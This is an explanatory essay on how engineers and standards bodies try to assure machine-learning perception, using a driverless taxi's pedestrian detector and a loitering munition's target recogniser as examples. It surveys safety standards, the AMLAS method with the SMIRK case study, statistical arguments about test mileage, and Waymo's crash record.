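Full neuron coverage would be weak evidence, partly because a few varied images may be enough to achieve it. In a common design, each neuron outputs zero unless the sum it computes is positive, and the combination of active and inactive neurons determines which calculation the network performs. A hundred neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, far more than anyone could test. Ordinary programs also have too many paths to test, but a tester can check each branch against the programmer's reason for writing it, whereas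 a neuron has no stated purpose to check against.

Neuron coverage also cannot reveal what a network never learned. If the training data contained no wheelchairs, the network may have no neuron that responds to them, and tests without wheelchairs could still reach 100 per cent coverage. Testers find functions missing from hand-written code by testing it against the requirements, but the detector lacks this step. Salay and Czarnecki are more hopeful and think such measures can serve the purpose of the original ones. These measures may help testers find unusual images, but they do not show that the network is free of unintended behaviour.

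Durand and colleagues would treat the network as a black box, much as engineers qualify hardware, instead of tracing inside it. In their illustrative analysis of an automated landing, the system is allowed to miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches but to produce a wrong pitch angle only once in a billion. The higher rate is acceptable because conventional components limit and monitor the detector's output. A separate team would keep the test images from the developers and use them to estimate the failure rate across the operating conditions. Durand and colleagues say Europe's aviation regulator considers such an estimate necessary but not sufficient.

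The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed an alternative to DO-178C called the Overarching Properties. The developer must show that the intended behaviour is correct and complete, that the system implements it, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, considered this approach hard to enforce without a checklist and saw no sign of wide adoption. The approach would also do little to help certify a pedestrian detector, because its developer cannot write a complete statement of the intended behaviour.

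### Usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

IEC 61508 also assumes conventional software development. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report, which sets no requirements, notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. Egawa and Mariani write in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (2022) that the drafters of TR 5469 worked in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508.

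TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their influence on safety. The examples in the right-hand column apply its levels to a driverless taxi.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, able to make decisions automatically | The pedestrian detector that triggers braking |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, unable to make such decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera lens |
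| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that helps to write the emergency braking code |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps to write the code for a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that avoids crowded streets |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect | A voice assistant for passengers on its own computer |

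It also sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. No known set of methods does so for Class III. One system can contain several classes. The C++ libraries that run a network can be Class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely Class II or III.

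At level D, existing standards are enough for every class. At all other levels, Class II needs additional requirements, and Class III has no accepted route. The taxi's detector is at level A1, so whether it has an accepted route depends on whether it belongs in Class II or Class III. To place it in Class II, the developer has to identify methods that would reduce the risk far enough, and it is disputed whether such methods exist. The classification is useful for sorting a project's components, but it cannot settle which class the detector belongs in, which is the hardest case.

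Developers who can reach level D have a strong reason to do so. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that helps operators see where leaking hydrogen is spreading, while an independent shutdown system runs on conventional safety logic. The designers place the model at level D, but level C is arguably a better fit, because operators who trust a wrong prediction may act late and leave more for the shutdown system to do. Separating the model from the shutdown system is sound, but a driverless taxi cannot easily do the same, because its shutdown system would also have to detect pedestrians.

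The TS 22440 series of technical specifications is meant to turn the report into requirements. According to BSI's listing, the series is needed because existing cross-industry safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. Developers are to use Part 1, on requirements, together with those standards, according to DIN's German project listing, *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

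### The argument from missing specifications

These gaps suggest an argument that nobody can assure perception, because assurance needs a specification and perception has none. Salay and colleagues come close to the second premise when they write that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". They cite evidence that people learn categories such as "pedestrian" partly from examples, and that rules only partly capture these categories.

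But a rule that captures part of a category is still a partial specification. Salay and Czarnecki describe several kinds. A necessary condition must be true of anything the detector reports as a pedestrian, for example that it is under eight feet tall. If a sufficient condition is true of an object, the detector must report a pedestrian, for example when the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, and is standing up. An invariance requires the detector's output to stay the same when the image changes in a particular way. For example, if *F* is the detector and *g* shifts the image by one pixel, then *F(g(I)) = F(I)* must hold for every image *I*.

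These rules cover infinitely many images, which no test set can do. But they are of limited use for the taxi, because a detector that never reports anybody satisfies every necessary condition and every invariance. Only a sufficient condition rules out such a detector, and a developer can check one only by defining "leg" and "arm" in terms of pixels, which is as hard as defining "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest describing bodies with jointed wire-frame models instead of words, though the models they propose still learn partly from examples.

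Partial specifications suit the munition better, because its worst error is a false detection. A rule that a tank is at least six metres long, checked using the munition's altitude and the scale of the image, would stop it from attacking a pedestrian or a small car, but not an ambulance built on a troop carrier's chassis.

A developer can also change the requirement from detecting pedestrians to detecting obstacles. Salay and Czarnecki think a programmer could fully specify "detect obstacles within ten metres" using lidar and radar, and a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians. This is the best answer to the second premise, at least for people already in the road. It helps less with a child on the pavement who is about to run out, because the car has to recognise a child to slow down in time.

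Ordinary requirements are incomplete too, which is an objection to the first premise. The team that wrote the brake requirement may have forgotten about ice, for example. But that omission is in one place, at the top of the V, and everything below it can still be checked against a specification. Once somebody notices the omission, the team can add a requirement and trace its consequences through the code. To add wheelchairs to a detector, however, the developer retrains it, which may change all the weights. Salay and colleagues observe that training can produce a different network even from the same data, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

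A more popular objection is that governments license human drivers without specifying how they recognise a pedestrian. An examiner only watches them drive, for less than an hour. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution IET, suggests something similar for AI assistants that do work for which people must pass a competence test. The assistants would be tested on criteria such as accuracy and precision, and retested at regular intervals.

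The driving test works because the examiner can take so much for granted. A candidate who stops for one pedestrian will also recognise a woman carrying a mattress, having lived among people for at least sixteen years or so. A network that has one of these abilities need not have the other, so a short test is much weaker evidence of what it will do next. An army could give a munition's recogniser the same picture test it gives its gunners, but the gunners bring knowledge that the test doesn't check, such as what an ambulance is for. Human drivers as a group also have an accident record covering trillions of miles. A fleet of driverless taxis could build up its own record, but each retraining in effect produces a new driver, which would be judged on its predecessor's record.

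The comparison does show that the first premise is too strong. Hardware shows this too, because engineers accept a small failure rate for it and estimate that rate by testing. To count a detector's errors, they need a sample that resembles real use and someone who can tell right answers from wrong ones, but they don't need a formal specification. A deeper worry in TR 5469 is that a vague specification can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety. For a driverless taxi, though, a regulator can set the limit in deaths per hour without specifying which patterns of pixels count as a pedestrian.

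Engineers can't assure perception the way they assure a brake controller under Part 6, by checking each step of the design against the one before. They may still be able to assure it, but the evidence has to come from counting errors or from other components that limit the harm. Counting errors is less reliable for a detector than for hardware, because worn parts fail more or less at random, while a detector's misses may all come from one shared weakness.

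## Standards that use data and operating conditions in place of a specification

Several standards bodies have accepted that nobody can fully specify perception, so their standards set requirements for data and operating conditions instead. The developer describes the conditions in which the system will operate and derives from them what the training and test data must contain. After training, the developer shows that the network performs well enough across all of those conditions. An assessor still cannot interpret the network's weights, but can check that the data cover the described conditions, for example by including people in the rain.

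### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 does not cover harm that occurs without a malfunction. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers such harm. It applies at every level of driving automation, wherever safety depends on complex sensors and algorithms to perceive the surroundings correctly. According to its introduction, the problem is particularly relevant to machine learning.

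The standard traces harm to a "functional insufficiency", which is either a gap in the specification or a component that does not perform well enough. An insufficiency causes harm only when a "triggering condition" activates it. In the taxi, the insufficiency might be the detector's weakness with low contrast, and the triggering condition might be a dark coat in front of a dark wall at dusk. The detector then outputs no box, the taxi fails to brake, and somebody gets hurt even though every part works as designed.

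Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They test the known hazardous scenarios and, if the risk is too high, change the design or restrict the operating conditions, for example by keeping a driverless taxi off unlit roads. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios with long test drives and simulation, add each scenario they discover to the known list, and estimate the risk that remains.

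This approach suits a pedestrian detector much better than line-by-line code review does. But the developer must supply the acceptance criterion. ISO's example is "one accident per X km", with X taken from traffic statistics. The standard also excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of the system. The 2022 edition is still in force, and ISO began studying a working draft of its replacement on 3 July 2026.

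### Data sets with a life cycle of their own

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in production vehicles. It covers more than perception. For example, it applies to an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, which ISO 21448 does not cover. The older standards still govern hazard analysis.

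The largest addition concerns data. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a data set goes through safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, much as software does. For the taxi, engineers might ask during the safety analysis what would happen if the data contained no wheelchairs, and would then set a minimum number of them in the requirements. The document also covers retraining and renewed approval after the vehicle is on the road.

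However, ISO concludes that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, to set detailed requirements for what makes a system safe enough. Each project must instead make its own safety argument, so two companies could follow the document and still hold their detectors to very different standards.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before it has agreement on a full standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, having abandoned an earlier plan to revise it in two parts. ISO plans to replace it with a series of full standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, the part on definitions and concepts, entered the work programme on 7 October 2026. A technical report with worked examples, which the German standards body DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, has been under way since June.

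### A ceiling on risk in aviation

The aviation industry has been more cautious. Since 2019 a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been drafting a guideline for aircraft and air traffic systems that contain learned models. In its presentation on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee limits the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service.

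The draft also limits how much harm a model's failure may cause. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. Developers must still carry out the usual hazard analysis, and they may use the new guideline only if the resulting grade is C or lower. A pedestrian detector that alone decides whether a taxi brakes would be well above a comparable limit.

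Within those limits, the developer treats the model and its data processing as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. Conventional standards apply to the rest of the system. For the constituent, the developer meets objectives for requirements, data quality and performance, which are stricter when a failure would have more serious effects. SAE International and EUROCAE hold that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This makes sense only if the developer derives the thresholds from the hazard analysis.

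The first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then planned to publish the guideline in June 2026. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The guideline does not cover information security or human factors, and the reports on those subjects are also drafts. A later issue is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

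The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has developed its own guidance in parallel. Its concept paper of March 2024 covers AI that assists people or works with them in a team, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Applicants must provide "learning assurance", which begins by defining the model's operational design domain and data requirements, and continues through training to verification on separate data. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI.

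### Coverage of five known weaknesses

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, checked standards and regulations against five weaknesses of the deep networks that cars use for perception:

- poor generalisation, when a network fails on scenes unlike its training data;
- inefficiency, when it needs more computing power than a car can spare and answers late;
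- lack of explainability, when nobody can work out why it gave its answer;
- implausible output, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air;
- lack of robustness, when small changes to the input, accidental or deliberate, alter the answer.

They judged ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive on the risks of machine learning. UL 4600, an American standard on safety cases, also names problems specific to deep networks. But none of the documents they examined fully covers all five weaknesses. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not mention deep networks, although ISO 21448 refers to machine learning and AI-based algorithms.

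Pavlitska and colleagues then rated how much each weakness could contribute to accidents and how much it could help an attacker. They rated poor generalisation and lack of robustness as the most serious. They considered implausible output a minor safety problem but a larger security problem, because an attacker could exploit it. They relied on their own judgement, without accident data or a panel of experts, so the ranking is only a reasonable first guess. Covering a weakness also requires little of a document, which can discuss generalisation at length without setting a test that a detector could fail.

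### Six stages for a stop-sign detector

A developer who wants such a test has to look outside the standards. The most fully developed method there is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it on paper to a detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car.

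**Scope.** Stage 1 works out what the car needs from the detector, whatever technology is inside. The team decides how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing by the number of signs the car will meet gives the permitted chance of missing any one of them. The camera sees each sign many times, so the team can convert that chance into a requirement per image. The example arrives at three:

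- The detector finds any stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of images taken within 80 metres of it.
- The chance of reporting a stop sign that does not exist is below 1 per cent in each image.
- The reported position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.

At 50 kilometres an hour and ten images a second, a car takes about 58 images over the last 80 metres, so the detector is allowed to miss a sign in about three of them. But if the 95 per cent is an average over all signs, a detector that misses one sign in twenty in every image would also pass. The limit on false reports allows up to 360 an hour, so the decision software would have to wait for several detections in a row before it braked.

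**Requirements on the model.** Stage 2 translates these needs into measures that machine learning engineers use. The example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score averages the detector's precision over all levels of recall, and counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the true box sufficiently. The detector must keep that score across a list of conditions:

| Feature | Values |
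|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Share of sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to sign | None, minor, severe |

Translating the requirements into a score can lose information. A detector that raises no false alarms and finds 90 per cent of the signs has an average precision of 0.90, yet it fails the original requirement to find 95 per cent. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the team to show that any model that reaches the score also meets the three requirements from stage 1.

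**Data.** In stage 3 the team writes four kinds of requirement for the data, which must be relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between classes, and complete, meaning that they cover the listed conditions. In the example, every image must resemble what the car's camera would record, and every sign must be found on British roads. Each box must enclose the whole sign, even where something hides part of it. The data set must have the same number of examples of each sign in the Highway Code, and must include every viable combination of the conditions in the table (at most 1,728).

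The team in the example then makes several decisions about its data that an assessor can question. It finds that its pictures come from Germany, so it has to remove signs that Britain does not use. It discards some pictures of speed limit signs because it has too many, and merges certain wildlife warnings into a single class because it has too few of them. It also lacks pictures of heavy rain, so it adds the rain artificially.

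Stage 4, training, produces many candidate models, and the developers log why they chose each design and setting. They start from a network that already worked in a self-driving lorry, assuming that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. Several candidates pass the internal tests, so the team picks the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false detections.

Stage 5, verification, uses data that the developers have never seen, ideally collected by people who are trying to make the model fail. The data should over-represent hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. In an illustrative fog test, the model's score drops below 0.90 once the fog exceeds 0.5 on an artificial scale. To use that result, the team still has to establish how thick a real fog 0.5 represents.

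Stage 6, deployment, puts the model into the car. The small onboard computer stores weights with fewer digits than the training machine, which can lower accuracy, so the team repeats the verification on the car's hardware. The team also sets up monitoring to detect when the car meets conditions it was not tested for.

AMLAS requires developers to record where each number came from, which none of the standards above does in comparable detail. It doesn't establish that the numbers are right. The open questions Paterson and colleagues list include how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective.

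### From "detect pedestrians" to data requirements

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a pedestrian detector, working independently of AMLAS's inventors. Their system, SMIRK, brakes a simulated car when radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision and a neural network identifies the object as a person. They deliberately chose easy conditions: a country road in clear daylight, a speed limit of 70 kilometres an hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

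The detector had to find 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7 per cent within 50. It could produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images and had to locate each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres. To limit consecutive misses, it also had to find the pedestrian in at least four of the five images in 99 per cent of five-image sequences.

The data requirements followed from these. The table lists them alongside suggestions for what a driverless taxi in a town might need, which are in the right-hand column.

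| Property | SMIRK's simulated country road | A taxi in town |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 to 100 metres | Also below 10 metres, where people step out beside the car |
| Occlusion | People partly outside the picture | People a quarter, half and three quarters hidden by vans, hedges and each other |
| Light and weather | Clear day, sun overhead | Dusk, low sun, street lighting, rain, fog, wet lenses |
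| Clothing and build | Six adults in three styles of dress, a boy, a male construction worker | Dark coats, umbrellas, costumes, wheelchairs, people carrying large objects |
| Posture and movement | Upright, from standing still to 15 km/h | Also sitting, lying, crouching, turning back |
| Labels | Box encloses the whole person and is at most 10% too large | The same, with a written rule for people pushing bicycles |
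| Sample count | 616 scenarios for each figure, 4,928 in all | A minimum number of different people for every combination above |

These requirements can be checked one by one, unlike a network's weights. Under the requirement on movement, for instance, no figure may stand still, and the scripts that Borg and colleagues describe move every figure at 1 to 4 metres a second.

The last row of the table requires the most testing. Five bands of distance, four degrees of occlusion, four kinds of light, four of weather and ten of clothing make 3,200 combinations. Adding three postures would raise that to 9,600. Testers often settle for covering every pair of conditions. Borg and colleagues had 2,430 possible test drives with a pedestrian and covered all the pairs in 25. But a pairwise test set can include dark clothing at dusk, and a half-hidden person at dusk, without including a half-hidden person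 in dark clothing at dusk. Dangerous misses are likely to come from combinations like that.

### A child and a construction worker

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a system is used and those in its training and test data. Even a small shift can reduce accuracy. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original.

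SMIRK is a more controlled case, because Borg and colleagues used different people for training and for the final test. The network trained on three adults: a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business casual. The independent testers then showed it about 67,500 images each of a businesswoman, a boy and the construction worker. The network missed the businesswoman in 0.11 per cent of her images, the construction worker in 0.08 per cent of his and the boy in 6.1 per cent of his.

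When the network missed the boy, he was nearly always more than 80 metres away, which is outside the required range, and filled only a few pixels. His small size in the image may explain the misses better than the absence of children from the training data. Separating the two explanations would require training a second network on data that includes children and comparing the results. The network also missed 16 per cent of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture, the only kind of occlusion tested.

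Adding a second network to recognise unfamiliar input had the clearest effect. This network compresses and then reconstructs each image, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data. SMIRK needed it because the detector alone mistook too many simple shapes, such as cones and pyramids, for people. The second network reduced false detections within 80 metres from 2.1 to 0.15 per 1,000 images, well inside the limit.

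But the second network also rejected real pedestrians. Misses within 50 metres rose from 165 images to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker, probably because nobody in the training data wore work clothes. The overall miss rate within 50 metres was 3.2 per cent, which was within the system's limit of 7 per cent. The three pedestrians went through the same scenarios, so each appeared in roughly 29,000 images at that range, and the miss rate for the construction worker alone was about 9 per cent.

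Averaging hid this failure, even though SMIRK's own requirements included detecting pedestrians regardless of their appearance. A limit on misses should apply separately to each group of people and each condition that matters, because the developer cannot know which of them will be common on a given street, and some groups, such as road workers, spend their days beside traffic.

The requirement on consecutive misses allowed up to 1 per cent of five-image sequences to contain two or more misses, but the test report used a limit of 3 per cent. The complete system's rate was 2.3 per cent, so it passed under the test report's limit but failed the requirement as written.

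In the 25 simulated drives with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres from the car. Missing a pedestrian in a few images therefore need not lead to an accident. But once SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it keeps treating it as one, so a single wrong rejection could turn an isolated miss into a lasting one.

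### The same method for a target recogniser

Stage 1 of AMLAS can be applied to the loitering munition with little trouble, but the later stages run into difficulties. Suppose a commander will accept a 1 per cent chance of an unintended engagement per launch, and the munition will pass over about 100 vehicles that are not targets. The recogniser must then wrongly trigger a strike on no more than about one in 10,000 such vehicles. The operating conditions can include the search area, season, altitude, time of day and mix of vehicles.

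Data on military targets are scarce. A taxi company can film pedestrians every day, but an army may have only three captured examples of an enemy rocket launcher. It can fly over them a hundred times and collect 100,000 infrared images, but they will all show the same three launchers, with the same paint and dents. If it reserves one launcher for verification, the network has two to learn from. The army then cannot meet the requirement to cover every combination of terrain, weather, damage and camouflage unless it generates most of the images by computer.

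Synthetic images work best for the target, because engineers know its shape, and less well for everything else. A main lesson that Borg and colleagues drew from SMIRK is that simulation particularly limits the validity of negative examples, the objects that the system must not react to. Their simulator offered five geometric shapes as negative examples. A munition's would have to include ambulances, grain lorries, buses with luggage on the roof and farm trailers that resemble launchers. Civilian vehicles are not secret, so the army can at least photograph them in large numbers, and it could insist on real images for all the negative examples in the verification data.

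Balancing the data also needs more care than it does for road signs. Developers can merge rare wildlife warnings into one class without harm, but merging a rare ambulance with the troop carrier whose chassis it shares would train the recogniser to identify the ambulance as a target.

The hardest problem is that the enemy can change the operating conditions, including in response to the detector itself. In Ukraine, Russian crews have welded metal sheds over their tanks to protect them from drones. The sheds hide the turret and most of the outline, so older images are a poor guide even though the crews were not trying to deceive a recogniser. Verification data for a munition therefore go out of date, perhaps within weeks. The civil standards offer little help, since ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and the aviation draft leaves out information security.

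A driverless taxi can pull over when fog exceeds its operating limits, and a munition can hold fire or abort if it detects that conditions have changed. A component that rejects unfamiliar input suits a munition better than a car, because a wrong rejection means missing a target rather than failing to detect a pedestrian. However, the component doesn't protect civilian vehicles that resemble familiar targets, such as an ambulance built on a troop carrier's chassis.

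Monitoring in service is also weaker for autonomous munitions than for driverless taxis. When a taxi brakes for a shadow, the company can retrieve the images and correct the label. A munition destroys itself along with whatever it hits, and often nobody can visit the site to find out what it hit. Unless the munition transmits its last images, the army may keep launching others with the same weakness.

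An army could respond by approving the recogniser for a much smaller set of conditions, such as one region, one season and a few vehicle types. The approval would have an expiry date, after which the army would have to repeat the verification on recent images. The army would also have to state which civilian vehicles the test included, and keep the munition away from places where other civilian vehicles are common.

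## How many miles or firings a statistical claim needs

The simplest way to find out how often a driverless car or a weapon fails is to run it repeatedly and count the failures. This takes many trials, because even a fairly dangerous system can go a long time without hurting anyone.

### The rule of three

Suppose a munition has a probability *p* of an unintended engagement on each launch, and the launches are independent. The chance that *n* launches all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a *p* of 1 per cent, 100 launches would all go well 37 per cent of the time, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that *p* is any lower. Statisticians usually want a run so long that a munition at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of achieving it. The limit they can then claim, with "95 per cent confidence", is the *p* that solves

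(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

An army therefore needs 299 clean launches to claim a rate below 1 per cent. If one launch goes wrong, the equation must include the chance of exactly one failure,

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

and the army needs 473 launches in total. With two failures it needs 628.

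The army has to decide how many failures to allow before testing starts. If it plans 299 launches with no failures allowed, sees one and then extends the test to 473, a munition with a failure rate right at the 1 per cent limit will pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. Planning the longer test from the start makes it less likely that a good munition will be rejected. One with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent has a 26 per cent chance of failing the 299-launch test, but only an 8 per cent chance of failing a 473-launch test that allows one failure.

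The same rule gives these figures for some of the targets that regulators and companies have proposed:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Testing needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Under one unintended engagement per 100 launches | 299 launches |
| Under one false target per 10,000 civilian vehicles | About 30,000 vehicles |
| Under one death per 100 million miles | 300 million miles |
| Under one death per 10 million hours (the EU's indicative limit) | 30 million hours, or 900 million miles at 30 mph |
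| Under one death per billion hours (Mobileye's proposal) | 3 billion hours, or 90 billion miles at 30 mph |

The first two rows describe almost the same test if each munition passes over 100 civilian vehicles. Without those vehicles, the 299 launches provide no evidence about unintended engagements. Firing at old tanks on an empty range mainly tests whether the munition flies and hits its target. An army could save money by flying the recogniser over civilian traffic on an unarmed drone and firing far fewer munitions to test everything else.

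The best-known calculation for cars is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car matches the human death rate would take 275 million miles without a death, or twelve and a half years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that a car kills 20 per cent fewer people than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. A small improvement takes far more miles to show because the tester has to wait for enough deaths to tell two similar rates apart. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) quotes Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety".

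That conclusion still holds for proving safety before release, but the mileage no longer looks impossible for a fleet already in service. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that the robotaxi company Waymo would need about 20 years to cover 300 million miles at 50,000 rides a week. The fleet then grew so much that it had covered 271 million miles by June 2026.

### A billion hours

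Showing by testing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of flying. In 1993 two pairs of researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in London, explained why no statistical method would avoid this. Butler and Finelli also considered running several independently written programs together. The combined failure rate is tiny if the programs fail independently, but confirming that they do would take as much testing as confirming the original claim.

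Littlewood and Strigini looked at what a tester may reasonably predict. If the tester starts with no information, treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after *n* hours without a failure the chance of another *t* hours without one is

n / (n + t).

For *t* = *n* this is one half. To be 95 per cent sure of a failure-free period, the tester must already have seen a failure-free period 19 times as long. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that even 1,000 copies of a system would need more than a century to accumulate a billion hours of operation.

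Judging by their safety record, airliners nevertheless appear to meet their target. Engineers justify their confidence that an airliner will meet the target mainly by examining its design and construction, and testing then adds to that confidence.

### Confidence before testing

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine prior confidence with test results. An assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it with the results. But nobody can honestly assign a probability to every possible rate, and a convenient guess may make the answer too optimistic. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports and assumes the worst about everything else.

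In a simple case, the assessor has confidence θ that the system has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have faults, it fails on each trial with some unknown probability *x*. After *n* clean trials, the chance of another *t* clean trials is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵗ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ].

The assessor picks the *x* that makes this probability as low as possible. With θ at 95 per cent and *t* ten times *n*, the worst case is about 96 per cent, whereas an assessor with no prior information would put the chance at one in eleven. The worst-case figure is the basis for Bloomfield and Rushby's statement that *n* clean hours can support a prediction for the next 10*n*.

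In this example, though, nearly all of the final 96 per cent comes from the 95 per cent assumed at the start. If the assessor is only 50 per cent confident that the system is free of faults, the worst case drops to 60 per cent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires high prior confidence to reduce road testing to a feasible level. The method still requires evidence about the design.

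*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to driverless cars under the same condition, that the design must allow strong expectations of safety before the car reaches the road. For a brake controller, these expectations can come from checking each step of the design. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) acknowledges that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance. A pedestrian detector cannot have a θ for freedom from faults, because every known detector misses some people.

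The assessor can make a weaker statement, such as that they are 90 per cent confident the detector fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests deriving such confidence from generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. But the usual bounds assume that the new data come from the same source as the training data, and for large networks they are often too loose to be useful. Prior confidence in the whole car is easier to justify if the car has conventional components that can stop it hitting things when the detector fails.

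### Small fleets first

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a procedure called bootstrapping, which lets an operator release a system before it has enough evidence for a claim about the system's full lifetime. A system that must eventually run for a billion hours starts with a small fleet, which might run for only 100,000 hours in its first year. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing without failure would be enough to justify releasing that fleet, and ten cars could complete them in six weeks. If the first year also passes without failure, its 100,000 hours support a claim about the next million, and the operator can enlarge the fleet.

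Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless-car safety, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Without other evidence, an uneventful first year is weak evidence that a much larger deployment in the second year will be safe. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts the procedure when it starts from justified prior confidence, but notes that the first users bear a higher estimated risk than later ones. They agree but consider this ethical because the estimated risk is tolerable at every stage and falls with experience.

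The reply is sound for risks that people have agreed to take, but pedestrians have not agreed to this one. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a critic who compares road trials with drug trials, where a company cannot excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that the patients might have died of cancer anyway. Bootstrapping at least requires the developer to justify the initial risk before exposing anyone to it. But if the prior confidence in a network is a guess, the estimate of that risk is also a guess.

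Bootstrapping assumes that nothing goes wrong. When a fault does occur, the operator has to investigate and repair it, as airlines do. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which repairs substantially improve long-term safety, even if some are imperfect and the fleet keeps running in the meantime.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo publishes the largest record of driverless operation. Through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company counts crashes regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with the American road safety regulator. It compares these crashes with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways.

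Waymo weights the crash figures for human drivers towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crashes are more common on dense streets. It also adjusts the injury-crash figures, assuming that people don't report 32 per cent of these crashes to the police.

| Crash outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
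| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

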